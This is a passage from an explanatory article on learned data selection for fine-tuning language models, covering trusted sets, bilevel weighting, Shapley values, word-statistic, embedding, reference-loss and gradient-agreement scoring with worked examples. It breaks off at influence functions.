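# Learned data selection for fine-tuning language models: filtering large noisy corpora with a small trusted set

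## A large noisy pool and a small trusted set

Learned data selection is a family of methods for choosing which examples to use when fine-tuning a language model, which means adapting a general model to a particular task or style of answering. The methods are useful when a developer has many examples of uneven quality, called the candidate pool, and far fewer that someone has checked, called the trusted set. (Papers also call the trusted set a validation, query, reference or safe set.) The trusted set is often too small to train on alone, but the developer can use it to judge examples in the pool. A pool example should be included in the training data if training on it makes the model better on the trusted set. The rule or trained model that makes this choice is called the selector. The difficulty is identifying which examples help without training the language model an impractical number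 of times.

### Fine-tuning, loss and gradient

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns grammar and general knowledge by predicting the next token across enormous amounts of mostly unlabeled text. Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a much smaller dataset.

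In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a desired response $y$. The loss measures how little probability the model gives to that response. For a response of $d$ tokens, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, write it as

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \log P_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

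where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y_{<j}$ for the part of the response before token $j$. The loss is zero when the model gives every token of the response probability 1, and about 0.69 when it gives each a probability of one half. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is true. Training on a wrong or dangerous answer makes the model more likely to produce it.

The gradient of the loss is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. A training step therefore moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \ell$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In practice, each step combines the gradients of a small batch of examples. Gradients differ between examples, so a step that lowers the loss on one can raise it on another.

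Developers judge a model on held-out data, meaning examples it did not train on, because a model can reach low training loss by memorizing. Data selection needs two held-out sets. The trusted set guides the choice of training examples. Because the selector favors examples that lower the loss on the trusted set, that loss is no longer a fair measure of the model, and the final figures have to come from a separate test set. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of subset selection, points out that holding out a validation set also uses up examples that might have improved the model in training.

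Two baselines help show whether a selector is useful. The full-data baseline is a model trained on the whole pool, and the random baseline is a model trained on a random subset of the same size as the selected one. If a selector beats the full-data baseline but only ties with the random baseline, the result shows only that less data was enough.

### What "noisy" means

The word covers at least four faults, and a trusted set that exposes one of them may miss the rest.

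Wrong answers are the classic fault in a noisy pool. *Data Valuation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Arık and Pfister, 2019) lists human labeling errors first among its reasons to treat training examples unequally. The trusted set for this fault contains examples of the same kind, with answers that someone has verified.

Other examples are correct but irrelevant to the target task. A general instruction collection may hold poems, code and translations, most of which do little to help train a model for school mathematics. In this case, the trusted set is a sample of the target task. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, call it a query set and drew theirs from tasks such as grade-school mathematics, coding and question answering. Yoon and colleagues' list includes two forms of this mismatch: inputs from a different place or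 time, and labels that are common in the training data but rare in the data the model will be used on.

An answer can also be on topic but unsafe. Shi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate the harmfulness of all 100,000 question-and-answer pairs from medical consultations in HealthCareMagic-100k on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 27.68% of the pairs received the relatively safe scores of 1 or 2. These ratings are one model's reading of a rubric, but they suggest that safe answers were a minority in a dataset that developers use to train medical chatbots. The trusted set was 25,000 answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten for safety and clinicians had then reviewed. The candidate pool also had 25,000 answers, of which 20,000 were rewritten but not reviewed by clinicians and 5,000 were originals with scores of 4 or 5, so a trusted set need not be smaller than the pool, though it usually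 is.

Comparing examples with a trusted set does not expose redundancy. Schmidt and colleagues cite numerous studies that found substantial repetition in training corpora. A repeated example may be correct, relevant and safe, and its tenth copy matches the trusted set as well as the first. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes matching a target distribution from diversifying the data. A trusted set helps with matching, but diversifying requires comparing pool examples with one another.

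The quality of an example can therefore be judged only against the trusted set, which defines the goal. *GradAlign* (2026), a selection method for the reinforcement learning of language models, gives the example of a developer who validates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then tests on AIME, a mathematics contest. The selector would work as designed but choose the wrong problems for AIME, because its trusted set represents MMLU.

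### The selection problem

Let $D = \{z_1, \dots, z_N\}$ be the pool, $Q = \{q_1, \dots, q_M\}$ the trusted set, and $B$ the budget, the number of pool examples that the developer may use. Write $\theta_S$ for the parameters that result from training on a subset $S$. The problem is to find

$$\hat S = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\; |S| \le B}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_S; q_j),$$

that is, the subset within budget whose trained model has the lowest average loss on the trusted set. Nayak and colleagues state it for subsets of exactly size $B$; Jha, Gupta and Nandi (2025), in *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning*, use an upper limit, as here. The awkward part is $\theta_S$. It hides an entire training run.

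Even a perfect solution may not give the developer low loss on every future input from the task, because the trusted set is only a sample of those inputs. In *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) constructed classification problems in which less than a third of the training data is enough for near-perfect accuracy. They proved that no selector, whatever its computing power, can reliably find such a subset unless the validation set is many times larger than the training set. With $n$ training and $v$ validation examples, the expected error stays on the order of $n/(n+v)$. The difficulty comes from rare kinds of example, because a selector cannot tell from the data which of them will matter at test time.

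That theorem rules out a general guarantee. It is less relevant to ordinary practice, because it uses worst-case problems built for the proof and assumes that the training and validation data come from the same distribution. When a noisy pool is paired with a cleaner trusted set, the distributions differ, and the trusted set carries information that the pool lacks.

Many methods replace the all-or-nothing choice with a weight for each pool example. The problem then becomes a bilevel optimization, in which the result of an inner problem (training the model) decides how good a choice in the outer problem (setting the weights) was:

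$$\min_{\omega}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_w; q_j), \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_w = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell(\theta; z_i) \quad \text{and} \quad w = \text{softmax}(\omega).$$

Each example has an adjustable number $\omega_i$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights $w_i$ with a fixed total, so one example can gain weight only if others lose it. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, explain that without the fixed total, the optimization could set every weight to zero and select nothing. The weights change smoothly, unlike membership in a subset, so gradient methods can be used to adjust them. A developer who wants a subset can rank the pool by weight and keep the top share, as Shi and colleagues do.

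A simpler remedy is to train on the pool and the trusted set together and tune only the balance between them. Xiao and colleagues call this direct mixing. Its weakness is that it still gives every pool example the same weight, including the harmful ones.

### Why trying every subset fails

Suppose the developer sorts the pool into 40 clusters of similar examples and chooses 4 whole clusters instead of single examples. There are $\binom{40}{4} = 91{,}390$ ways to pick them, and each needs its own training run. At an hour per run, that is more than ten years of computing. Jha and colleagues worked with 64 clusters, which gives 635,376 ways to choose four. Trying every selection of single examples would be completely impractical, since there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 examples out of 1,000.

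A greedy search, which builds the subset by repeatedly adding the example that helps most, takes far fewer training runs. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, note that the number of runs becomes polynomial rather than exponential, though the case for greedy search depends on additions bringing diminishing returns. Greedily choosing 100 examples out of 1,000 still takes 95,050 training runs. An efficient exact method is also unlikely, since *Training Data Subset Selection for Regression with Controlled Generalization Error* (2021) shows that choosing a subset under limits on validation error is NP-hard even for regression, a far simpler task than language modeling. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently.

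### The worth of a single example

If searching over subsets is hopeless, one can try to give each example a score, a number for its expected usefulness, and keep the highest. Two definitions of such a score follow directly from the goal. Let $V(S)$ be the performance on the trusted set of a model that trained on $S$. The leave-one-out value of example $i$ is the performance that its removal costs:

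$$V(D) - V(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Computing leave-one-out influence for a pool of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs, one with everything and one without each example, so a pool of 100,000 examples requires 100,001 fine-tuned models. Reliable estimates take even more runs, because two runs on identical data give slightly different models, and removing one example from a large pool may change the model less than this random variation does. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), reducing the error of the estimates to $\sigma$ takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ runs, so halving the error quadruples the number of runs.

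Leave-one-out value also undervalues duplicates, a flaw that more computing can't fix. Suppose training on a certain example raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, and the pool holds two copies of it. Removing either copy alone doesn't change accuracy, because the other still supplies the gain, so both receive a value of zero. A selector that dropped every zero-value example would remove both copies and lose the ten points. Yoon and colleagues call this a basic limitation of the method.

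Data Shapley avoids the flaw by measuring what an example adds to every possible subset of the others. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. With one standard choice of constant, the value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr].$$

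Equivalently, an example's value is how much adding it improves the model, averaged over every order in which the examples can be added one by one. Whichever of the two copies above comes first adds ten points and the other adds nothing, so each gets a value of five.

Ghorbani and Zou flipped labels in three datasets and inspected the examples in order of value, lowest first. Data Shapley found the mislabeled examples soonest, while leave-one-out did about as well as random inspection on two of the three models. In another test, the pool was 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from an image search, and the target was a set of expert-labeled medical images. Deleting the pictures with negative value and reweighting the others raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%.

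Those models were small because exact Shapley values take so much computation. The number of subsets doubles with every example, so even 40 clusters give about 1.1 trillion. Yang and Chen (2026), in *Local Shapley*, classify the exact computation as #P-hard, which again means that no known method is efficient in general. Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders of the examples and stopped partway through each one once adding more made little difference. That still requires retraining many times, and Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, judge retraining-based estimates infeasible for large general-purpose models.

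Even with unlimited computation, choosing the examples with the highest individual scores may not produce a good subset. Suppose the budget is two examples, and the candidates are the two copies worth five points each and a third example that always adds four. Choosing by score selects both copies and reaches 80%. One copy and the third example would reach 84%, because the second copy adds nothing to the first. Tian and colleagues attribute Data Shapley's uneven record in data selection to this kind of interaction. They note that the top of the ranking can fill up with duplicates or with examples of a single class, and that the resulting subset can be no better than a random one.

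### Three routes to an approximation

Practical selectors estimate the answer to the exact problem with one or a few training runs. The approach that needs the least compute is to compare pool examples with the trusted set. A selector can score an example by how closely its text, or a numerical representation of its meaning, resembles the trusted set. It can also compare gradients, as the 2024 method LESS does. If a pool example's gradient points the same way as the trusted set's, a training step on that example should lower the loss on the trusted set. This gradient comparison is related to Data Shapley. Wang and colleagues restricted the Shapley value to single training steps and showed that, to a first approximation, it reduces to the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, a standard measure of how far two directions agree.

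A second group of methods treats the data weights in the bilevel problem as parameters and uses differentiation to work out how a small change in each would alter the trusted-set loss after training. *SEAL* (2024) learns weights this way so that the fine-tuned model fits a set of safe examples. Finishing the inner training after every weight adjustment would take too much compute, so these methods alternate between updating the model and updating the weights.

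The remaining approach is reinforcement learning. The selector proposes some data, a model trains on them, and the improvement on the trusted set becomes the reward that makes similar proposals more or less likely. The method works even with measures such as accuracy that have no useful gradient. Yoon and colleagues used it in 2019 to train a selector that chooses single examples, and Jha and colleagues used it to train one that chooses clusters. Computing each reward requires some training, so Jha and colleagues used a proxy model, which is smaller and needs less compute than the model they meant to fine-tune.

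## Scoring examples by resemblance to the trusted set

Scoring by resemblance assumes that pool examples similar to the trusted set will help the model. Word counts, vector representations of meaning and the losses of a second model can all measure this similarity without gradients.

### Word statistics

Developers of speech recognition and machine translation met the selection problem long before today's language models. They had a little text from the domain they cared about and a great deal of other text. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, trained two small language models, one on the in-domain text $I$ (the trusted set) and one on a random sample of the pool $N$. They scored each pool sentence $s$ by

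$$H_I(s) - H_N(s),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, the average loss per word under each model. A low score means that the sentence is more predictable for the model of the trusted text than for the model of the pool. Moore and Lewis kept every sentence below a threshold, which they chose using held-out in-domain text.

Earlier methods used only the first term. The trouble with that is that a short, bland sentence is predictable under almost any model, and subtracting the second term corrects for it. Moore and Lewis justified the subtraction with Bayes' rule. Suppose the pool contains a hidden part $N_I$ with the same distribution as the trusted text. The probability that a sentence from the pool belongs to that part is

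$$P(N_I \mid s, N) = \frac{P(s \mid I)\, P(N_I \mid N)}{P(s \mid N)}.$$

The factor $P(N_I \mid N)$ is the same for every sentence, so the ranking depends only on the ratio $P(s \mid I)/P(s \mid N)$. The cross-entropy difference is the negative logarithm of this ratio, divided by the length of the sentence.

Moore and Lewis used 48 million words of European Parliament proceedings as the trusted text and 3.4 billion words of English newswire as the pool. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, on later proceedings. A model trained on the whole pool had a perplexity of 135. Selecting by the first term alone lowered it to 124 with 36% of the pool, and selecting by the difference lowered it to 101 with less than 7%. Random subsets were always worse than the full pool. The models predicted each word from the three before it, and Moore and Lewis did not test whether translations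 improved.

The method needs a pool whose wording differs from that of the trusted set. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) points out that the method treats the two collections as opposite ends of a single spectrum. If both come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and the method can't rank them. A fine-tuning pool can come close to this when its good and bad answers are written in the same style.

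Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, built a faster method, DSIR, on the same ratio. It gives each pool example $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)},$$

and estimates both probabilities by counting. The features are single words and pairs of adjacent words. A hash function assigns each feature to one of 10,000 buckets, and the probability of a text is the product of the frequencies of its buckets. Hashing keeps the table small, but unrelated features can land in the same bucket. In an illustration from *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025), the sentence "I love Montreal." has five features, and two of them collide.

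A small example with single words shows the arithmetic. Suppose the trusted set consists of school arithmetic and the word frequencies are these:

| Word | Share of trusted set | Share of pool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| total | 2% | 0.5% | 4 |
| apples | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| poem | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1/8 |

The text "total the apples" has weight 4 × 1 × 2 = 8, and "the poem" has weight 1/8. With the same word frequencies, Moore and Lewis's score is −1 bit per word for the first text and +1.5 for the second, so both methods rank the arithmetic text first.

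DSIR then draws examples at random without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the pool held only these two texts, the first draw would pick the arithmetic text 64 times out of 65. An equivalent procedure is to add random Gumbel noise to each log-weight and keep the examples with the highest totals. Drawing at random is meant to reproduce the spread of the trusted set, whereas keeping the highest weights would favor its most typical wording. In Xie and colleagues' tests of further pretraining on narrow domains, this made little difference. DSIR averaged 83.8 on eight classification tasks, against 83.7 for keeping the top scores of a classifier and 82.6 for random selection. DSIR's advantage was speed. It selected 100 million documents from a 1.6-billion-example corpus in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

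This kind of score depends on a document's length as well as its mix of words. "The poem the poem" has the same mix of words as "the poem", but its weight is 1/64 instead of 1/8. Log-ratios are negative on average over pool text, so a typical document's score falls as the document gets longer, and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) notes that DSIR therefore favors short documents. Moore and Lewis had found the same problem in 2010. Without division by length, their score had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, and selecting by it was not significantly better than selecting at random. Xie and colleagues' main tests used examples of a fixed 256 tokens, which hid the problem. Fine-tuning responses range from one letter to several pages, so the average per word is safer there. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* tests such an average and a newer word-frequency method,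 the UCE-filter. The UCE-filter's objective corresponds to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the word distributions of the corpus and the target benchmark.

### Embeddings and hidden states

"What is a quarter of 20?" and "Find 25% of 20" ask for the same calculation but have only "of 20" in common. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score for a pool example $x$ and a trusted example $q$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors,

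$$\cos(e(x), e(q)) = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(q)}{\lVert e(x) \rVert\, \lVert e(q) \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The vectors can also come from a language model. For each token, such a model computes hidden states, which are internal vectors that it uses to predict what comes next. RDS+, the representation that Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, averages the hidden states $h_i$ of the last layer and gives later tokens more weight:

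$$e(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j}.$$

In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They increase because each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so later states can reflect more of the text and only the last can reflect all of it.

Ivison and colleagues chose this design by testing alternatives. They selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven tasks and trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on each selection. The weighted average led to a mean score of 46.4, against 45.8 for a plain average and 45.4 for the last token's state alone. Each figure comes from single training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. The choice of text mattered more. Using only the prompts lowered the score to 43.2, while using only the responses still gave 45.1, even though the response to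 a multiple-choice question may be a single letter. Responses may have worked better than prompts because they show the format and style a task calls for.

The model that computes the vectors doesn't have to be the one being trained. Ivison and colleagues used each of eight models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, to select data for eight models. Average results ranged from 60.5 to 63.0, with no clear advantage from using a larger selector or matching the selector to the trained model.

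### The loss under a reference model

Moore and Lewis compared the loss under a model of the pool with the loss under a model of the trusted text. Reducible holdout loss selection, or RHO-LOSS, replaces the first of these with the model in training. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, defined the score of an example as

$$s(x, y) = \ell(\theta_t; x, y) - \ell(\theta_{\text{ref}}; x, y),$$

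where $\theta_t$ are the current parameters and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ those of a reference model that has trained only on held-out data. At each step, their procedure draws a large batch at random, scores every example in it and trains on the top tenth.

Invented losses for four examples show why the difference is more useful than either loss alone:

| Pool example | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
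|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Unlike anything in the trusted set | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Correct, relevant and new | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The score is high only when the current model does badly on an example and training on the trusted set is enough to do well on it. An example with a randomly wrong label does not score high, because nothing in the trusted set makes that label predictable. Selecting for high current loss alone would pick such mislabeled examples first, while selecting for low loss would pick examples the model has already learned.

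The formula also has a derivation from the original goal, which is to find the example that would most reduce the loss on the trusted set $Q$. Write $D_t$ for the data that the model has trained on so far. If learning followed Bayes' rule exactly, then

$$\log \frac{p(Q \mid D_t, x, y)}{p(Q \mid D_t)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid x, D_t, Q)}{p(y \mid x, D_t)},$$

where $p(Q \mid \cdot)$ is the probability of the trusted answers given their prompts. The left side is how much the pool example would help with the trusted set. The right side is how much the trusted set helps with the pool example, and it is far cheaper to compute. Instead of training on every candidate and testing on the trusted set, one can train on the trusted set and test on every candidate.

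Computing the right side exactly still requires a reference model trained on both $D_t$ and $Q$ and updated after every step. Mindermann and colleagues instead used a fixed model trained only on $Q$, and often a smaller one. They tested these shortcuts on handwritten digits, where they could compute a close approximation to the exact score. The rank correlation with that approximation was 0.63 for the fixed reference model and 0.51 for a smaller one, so the practical score only roughly tracks the quantity in the derivation.

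It was still accurate enough to avoid bad labels. When Mindermann and colleagues replaced 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with random ones, RHO-LOSS reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for uniform sampling and 28% for selecting the examples with the highest loss. Five of their seven datasets contained images. The other two were short text-classification tasks, and on one of them, judging whether sentences are grammatical, RHO-LOSS reached 80% and uniform sampling 76%. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) applied the idea to language models, using a small proxy model for the reference losses. The method saves training steps, but *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three kinds of extra computation it requires: training the reference model, running it once over the whole pool, and computing losses for the many candidates in each batch that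 the model never trains on.

The score can fail to distinguish correct examples that are rare or hard from mistakes, because both losses are high when the reference model cannot predict the answer. Mindermann and colleagues see the low scores of outliers as an advantage, since outliers seldom come up at test time, but they also warn that selection might neglect data about minority groups.

A trusted set of a few dozen examples is too small to train a good reference model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, did without one by putting the trusted examples into the prompt:

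$$s(x, y) = \ell(y \mid x; \theta_t) - \ell(y \mid x, Q; \theta_t).$$

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues use this as a proxy for training on those examples. An answer scores high if putting the trusted examples before the question makes it much more likely. They compute both likelihoods with the current model, so the scores stay up to date during training. Within each batch, they rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and use them as weights instead of discarding examples. The prompt length limits how many trusted examples they can use at once.

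*InstructDiff* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models without using a trusted set. It tunes a copy of the base model on a random tenth of the pool and measures how each example's loss changes. It discards the tenth of examples whose loss fell most and the tenth whose loss fell least or rose. From the rest, it keeps those with the lowest values of a second measure, the fall in the model's uncertainty about each next token. Skipping the loss filter lowered the average score on medical questions from 56.4 to 50.9. RHO-LOSS would rank the first discarded group highest. Su and colleagues describe that group as near-duplicates with little left to teach, which is plausible when the reference model has trained on the pool itself. Such a reference model also learns the pool's errors. If most of the answers share a fault, tuning on a random sample makes the fault more predictable to the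 model, and only comparison with a trusted set would reveal that it is a fault.

### From scores to a subset

Word statistics and reference losses give each pool example a single score, while embeddings give it a separate similarity to each trusted example. The developer then needs a rule for selecting a subset from these similarities, and the choice of rule matters when the trusted set covers several kinds of task.

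Suppose the trusted set has one question on adding fractions and one request for a letter of condolence. The pool has five candidates, and we can select two of them.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the fractions question | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Similarity to the letter request | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Best match | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

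The simplest rule, which Nayak and colleagues call doubly greedy, scores each candidate by its best match and keeps the top $B$. Here it selects a and b, which both concern fractions, so the model gets no training on letters. Averaging the two rows would not help, because the rule would then select c and a.

Greedy round-robin selection cycles through the trusted examples, each time adding the remaining candidate most similar to the current example, until the budget runs out. It adds a for the fractions question and d for the letter request, so the selection covers both tasks. But if the pool contained nothing like a letter, the method would still fill half of the budget with the candidates closest to the letter request, even though they would match it poorly.

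Ivison and colleagues extend round-robin selection to whole tasks. They score a candidate for a task by its best match among that task's trusted examples, then select candidates for each task in turn. They also tried averaging the scores over tasks, but similarities were higher for grade-school mathematics than for open-ended chat, so mathematics would have dominated the selection.

Optimal transport replaces turns with a division of probability. Imagine that each of the $M$ trusted examples has an amount $1/M$ of mass to send to the pool, and that sending it costs the amount times the distance. If cost were the only concern, each trusted example would send everything to its nearest candidate. Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), in *TSDS*, therefore add a penalty for concentration. With $\gamma_{ij}$ for the mass sent from trusted example $i$ to candidate $j$ and $d_{ij}$ for the distance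 between them, they solve

$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0}\; \frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij} d_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\, G(\gamma), \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{M},$$

where $G$ measures how far the plan is from spreading the mass evenly over the pool, $C$ is a scaling constant, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between closeness and diversity.

For one natural choice of $G$, the solution is for each trusted example to divide its mass equally among its $K$ nearest candidates, giving each $1/(KM)$, where $\alpha$ determines $K$. This rule is called KNN-Uniform. With $K = 2$ in the example above, a, b, d and e receive a quarter each and c receives nothing. A candidate among the two nearest to both trusted examples would receive half. Liu and colleagues then sample the training set in proportion to the mass, while Nayak and colleagues keep the $B$ candidates with the most mass.

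Duplicates distort this division. If 100 of the nearest candidates are copies of one text, that text gets 100 times the mass of any other. A variant called KNN-KDE estimates how crowded each candidate's neighborhood is and divides its share accordingly, so three identical copies each count as a third of an example. Liu and colleagues found that performance held steady even when they repeated 1% of the candidates up to 1,000 times. With random sampling, the three copies together have the same chance of being selected as one normal example. Under a top-$B$ rule, each copy ranks below every equally relevant text that has no duplicates, so the selection can lose all three, as it can with leave-one-out values.

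Nayak and colleagues added a rule in 2026 that solves a transport problem directly. Standard optimal transport fixes the totals on both sides, so every candidate would have to receive its share, however irrelevant it was. Their unbalanced version replaces the fixed totals with penalties for missing them. In their settings, each trusted example still sends its full amount, but the penalty on the pool side is close to zero, so irrelevant candidates can receive nothing. No rule was best in all their comparisons, though doubly greedy selection was often the weakest.

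### Where resemblance fails

Suppose the trusted set contains the problem 1/2 + 1/4 with the answer 3/4, and the pool contains 1/2 + 1/3 with the answer 2/5, which comes from adding the numerators and the denominators separately. The correct answer is 5/6. The wrong example matches the trusted one in subject, vocabulary and format. Correcting it would alter only two digits, so its word counts would hardly change and its embedding would probably move very little. Filtering by resemblance is therefore good at removing irrelevant examples but poor at removing errors. The medical pool of Shi and colleagues has the same problem, because its harmful answers cover the same kinds of symptoms and treatments as its safe ones.

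Reference losses do better in this case, because they measure how probable the answer is given the question. A reference model that has learned to add fractions will give 2/5 a low probability. One that hasn't may give 2/5 and 5/6 similar losses, in which case the score doesn't indicate which is right.

A theorem by Nayak and colleagues places the problem more exactly. They show that the selection rules above all try, roughly, to reduce the transport distance $W_1$ between the subset $S$ and the trusted set $Q$. They then bound the loss on test data $T$:

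$$L_T(\theta_S) \le W_1(S, Q) + W_1(Q, T) + L_S(\theta_S) + \text{further terms}.$$

Selection by resemblance targets only the first term. A subset can be close to the trusted set and still contain contradictory answers, which raise the training loss $L_S(\theta_S)$. Another term grows when no single model can do well on the subset, the trusted set and the test data together. The proof assumes a type of loss that excludes the next-token loss used to train language models, so the bound can explain the failure but cannot predict its size.

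Even among correct examples, the closest match may not be the most useful. Word counts and embeddings from a fixed model give the same scores regardless of what the model being trained has already learned, and a near-copy of a trusted example may add nothing new. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HARP* that high embedding similarity does not guarantee a gain in accuracy. Nayak and colleagues sorted a pool into ten bands by distance from the trusted set and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. When they measured distance with RDS+ or sentence embeddings, it was only weakly related to the loss on the trusted set. For BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the farthest band by RDS+ distance produced the lowest loss.

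## Scoring examples by gradient agreement with the trusted set

Gradient methods compare how training on each example and on the trusted set would change the model, whereas resemblance scores compare only the texts. Two similar examples can therefore get very different gradient scores if one would help on the trusted set and the other would hurt. Computing gradients takes far more computation than counting words, and several newer methods were designed mainly to reduce that computation.

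### The effect of one training step

Write $g_p$ for the gradient of the loss on a pool example $p$ and $g_q$ for the gradient on a trusted example $q$. A training step on $p$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_p$. For a small move $\delta$ in any direction, the loss on $q$ changes by about $g_q \cdot \delta$, because the gradient gives the slope of the loss in every direction at once. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

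$$\ell(\theta - \eta g_p;\, q) - \ell(\theta;\, q) \approx -\eta\, g_q \cdot g_p.$$

The inner product on the right multiplies the two gradients coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The step on $p$ should lower the loss on $q$ when this sum is positive and raise the loss when it is negative.

Two coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic, though real gradients have millions or billions. Suppose the trusted gradient is (1, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1.

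| Candidate gradient | Inner product | Predicted change in trusted loss | Size of gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | −0.06 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| (3, 10) | 3.0 | −0.30 | 10.4 | 0.29 |
| (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.5 | +0.05 | 0.5 | −0.93 |

The order of the first two candidates depends on the measure. The inner product ranks (3, 10) higher because its step would lower the trusted loss five times as much. The cosine divides out the size of the gradients and ranks (0.6, 0.8) higher because its step lowers the trusted loss more per unit of distance the parameters move. Most of the movement from (3, 10) is in a direction that doesn't reduce the loss on this trusted example and may well affect others.

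The approximation also ignores curvature. Suppose the trusted loss curves upward along the second coordinate, with a second derivative of 1. The step on (3, 10) moves one unit along that coordinate and adds 0.5 to the loss, which more than cancels the predicted gain of 0.3. At a learning rate of 0.001, the gain is 0.003 and the curvature adds only 0.00005, because its effect shrinks with the square of the step. Fine-tuning uses even smaller rates. In *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) computed both terms for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found the curvature term generally negligible at learning rates up to 0.0001. That supports the formula for a single step, but over hundreds of steps the gradients themselves change.

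### Length and outliers

Although the inner product predicts the drop in loss, one reason to use the cosine instead is that responses differ in length. The loss of a response is an average over its tokens, so its gradient is an average of token gradients, which partly cancel. Suppose each token gradient is a shared signal of size 1 plus independent noise of size 10. A one-token response then has a gradient of size about 10, and a 100-token response has one of about 1.4. Both contain the same signal, but the inner-product scores of short responses vary much more, so short responses can fill the top of the ranking.

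Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in *LESS*, though they doubt that the noise in neighboring tokens is independent. When they selected data for BIG-Bench Hard by inner product, the chosen responses averaged 19 tokens, versus 101 when they selected by cosine and 105 in a random sample. The model trained on the short responses scored 37.4, compared with 38.9 for random selection and 41.5 for cosine selection.

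The other reason is outliers. The model usually assigns low probability to a wrong answer, which produces a large gradient. The inner product can then give the example a high score even if its gradient agrees only slightly with the trusted set's, as with (3, 10).

Dividing by size has a drawback too. A candidate with gradient (0.006, 0.008) has the same cosine as one with gradient (0.6, 0.8), although a step on it would help a hundred times less. Its gradient may be small because the model has already learned it. A selector that uses only the cosine can't distinguish this example from one the model can still learn from.

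### From influence functions to TracIn

Gradient scores started as a way to explain a model's predictions. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the average training loss. The effect of extra weight on example $z$ on the loss for $q$ is

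$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = -\nabla \ell(\hat\theta; q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\hat\theta; z),$$

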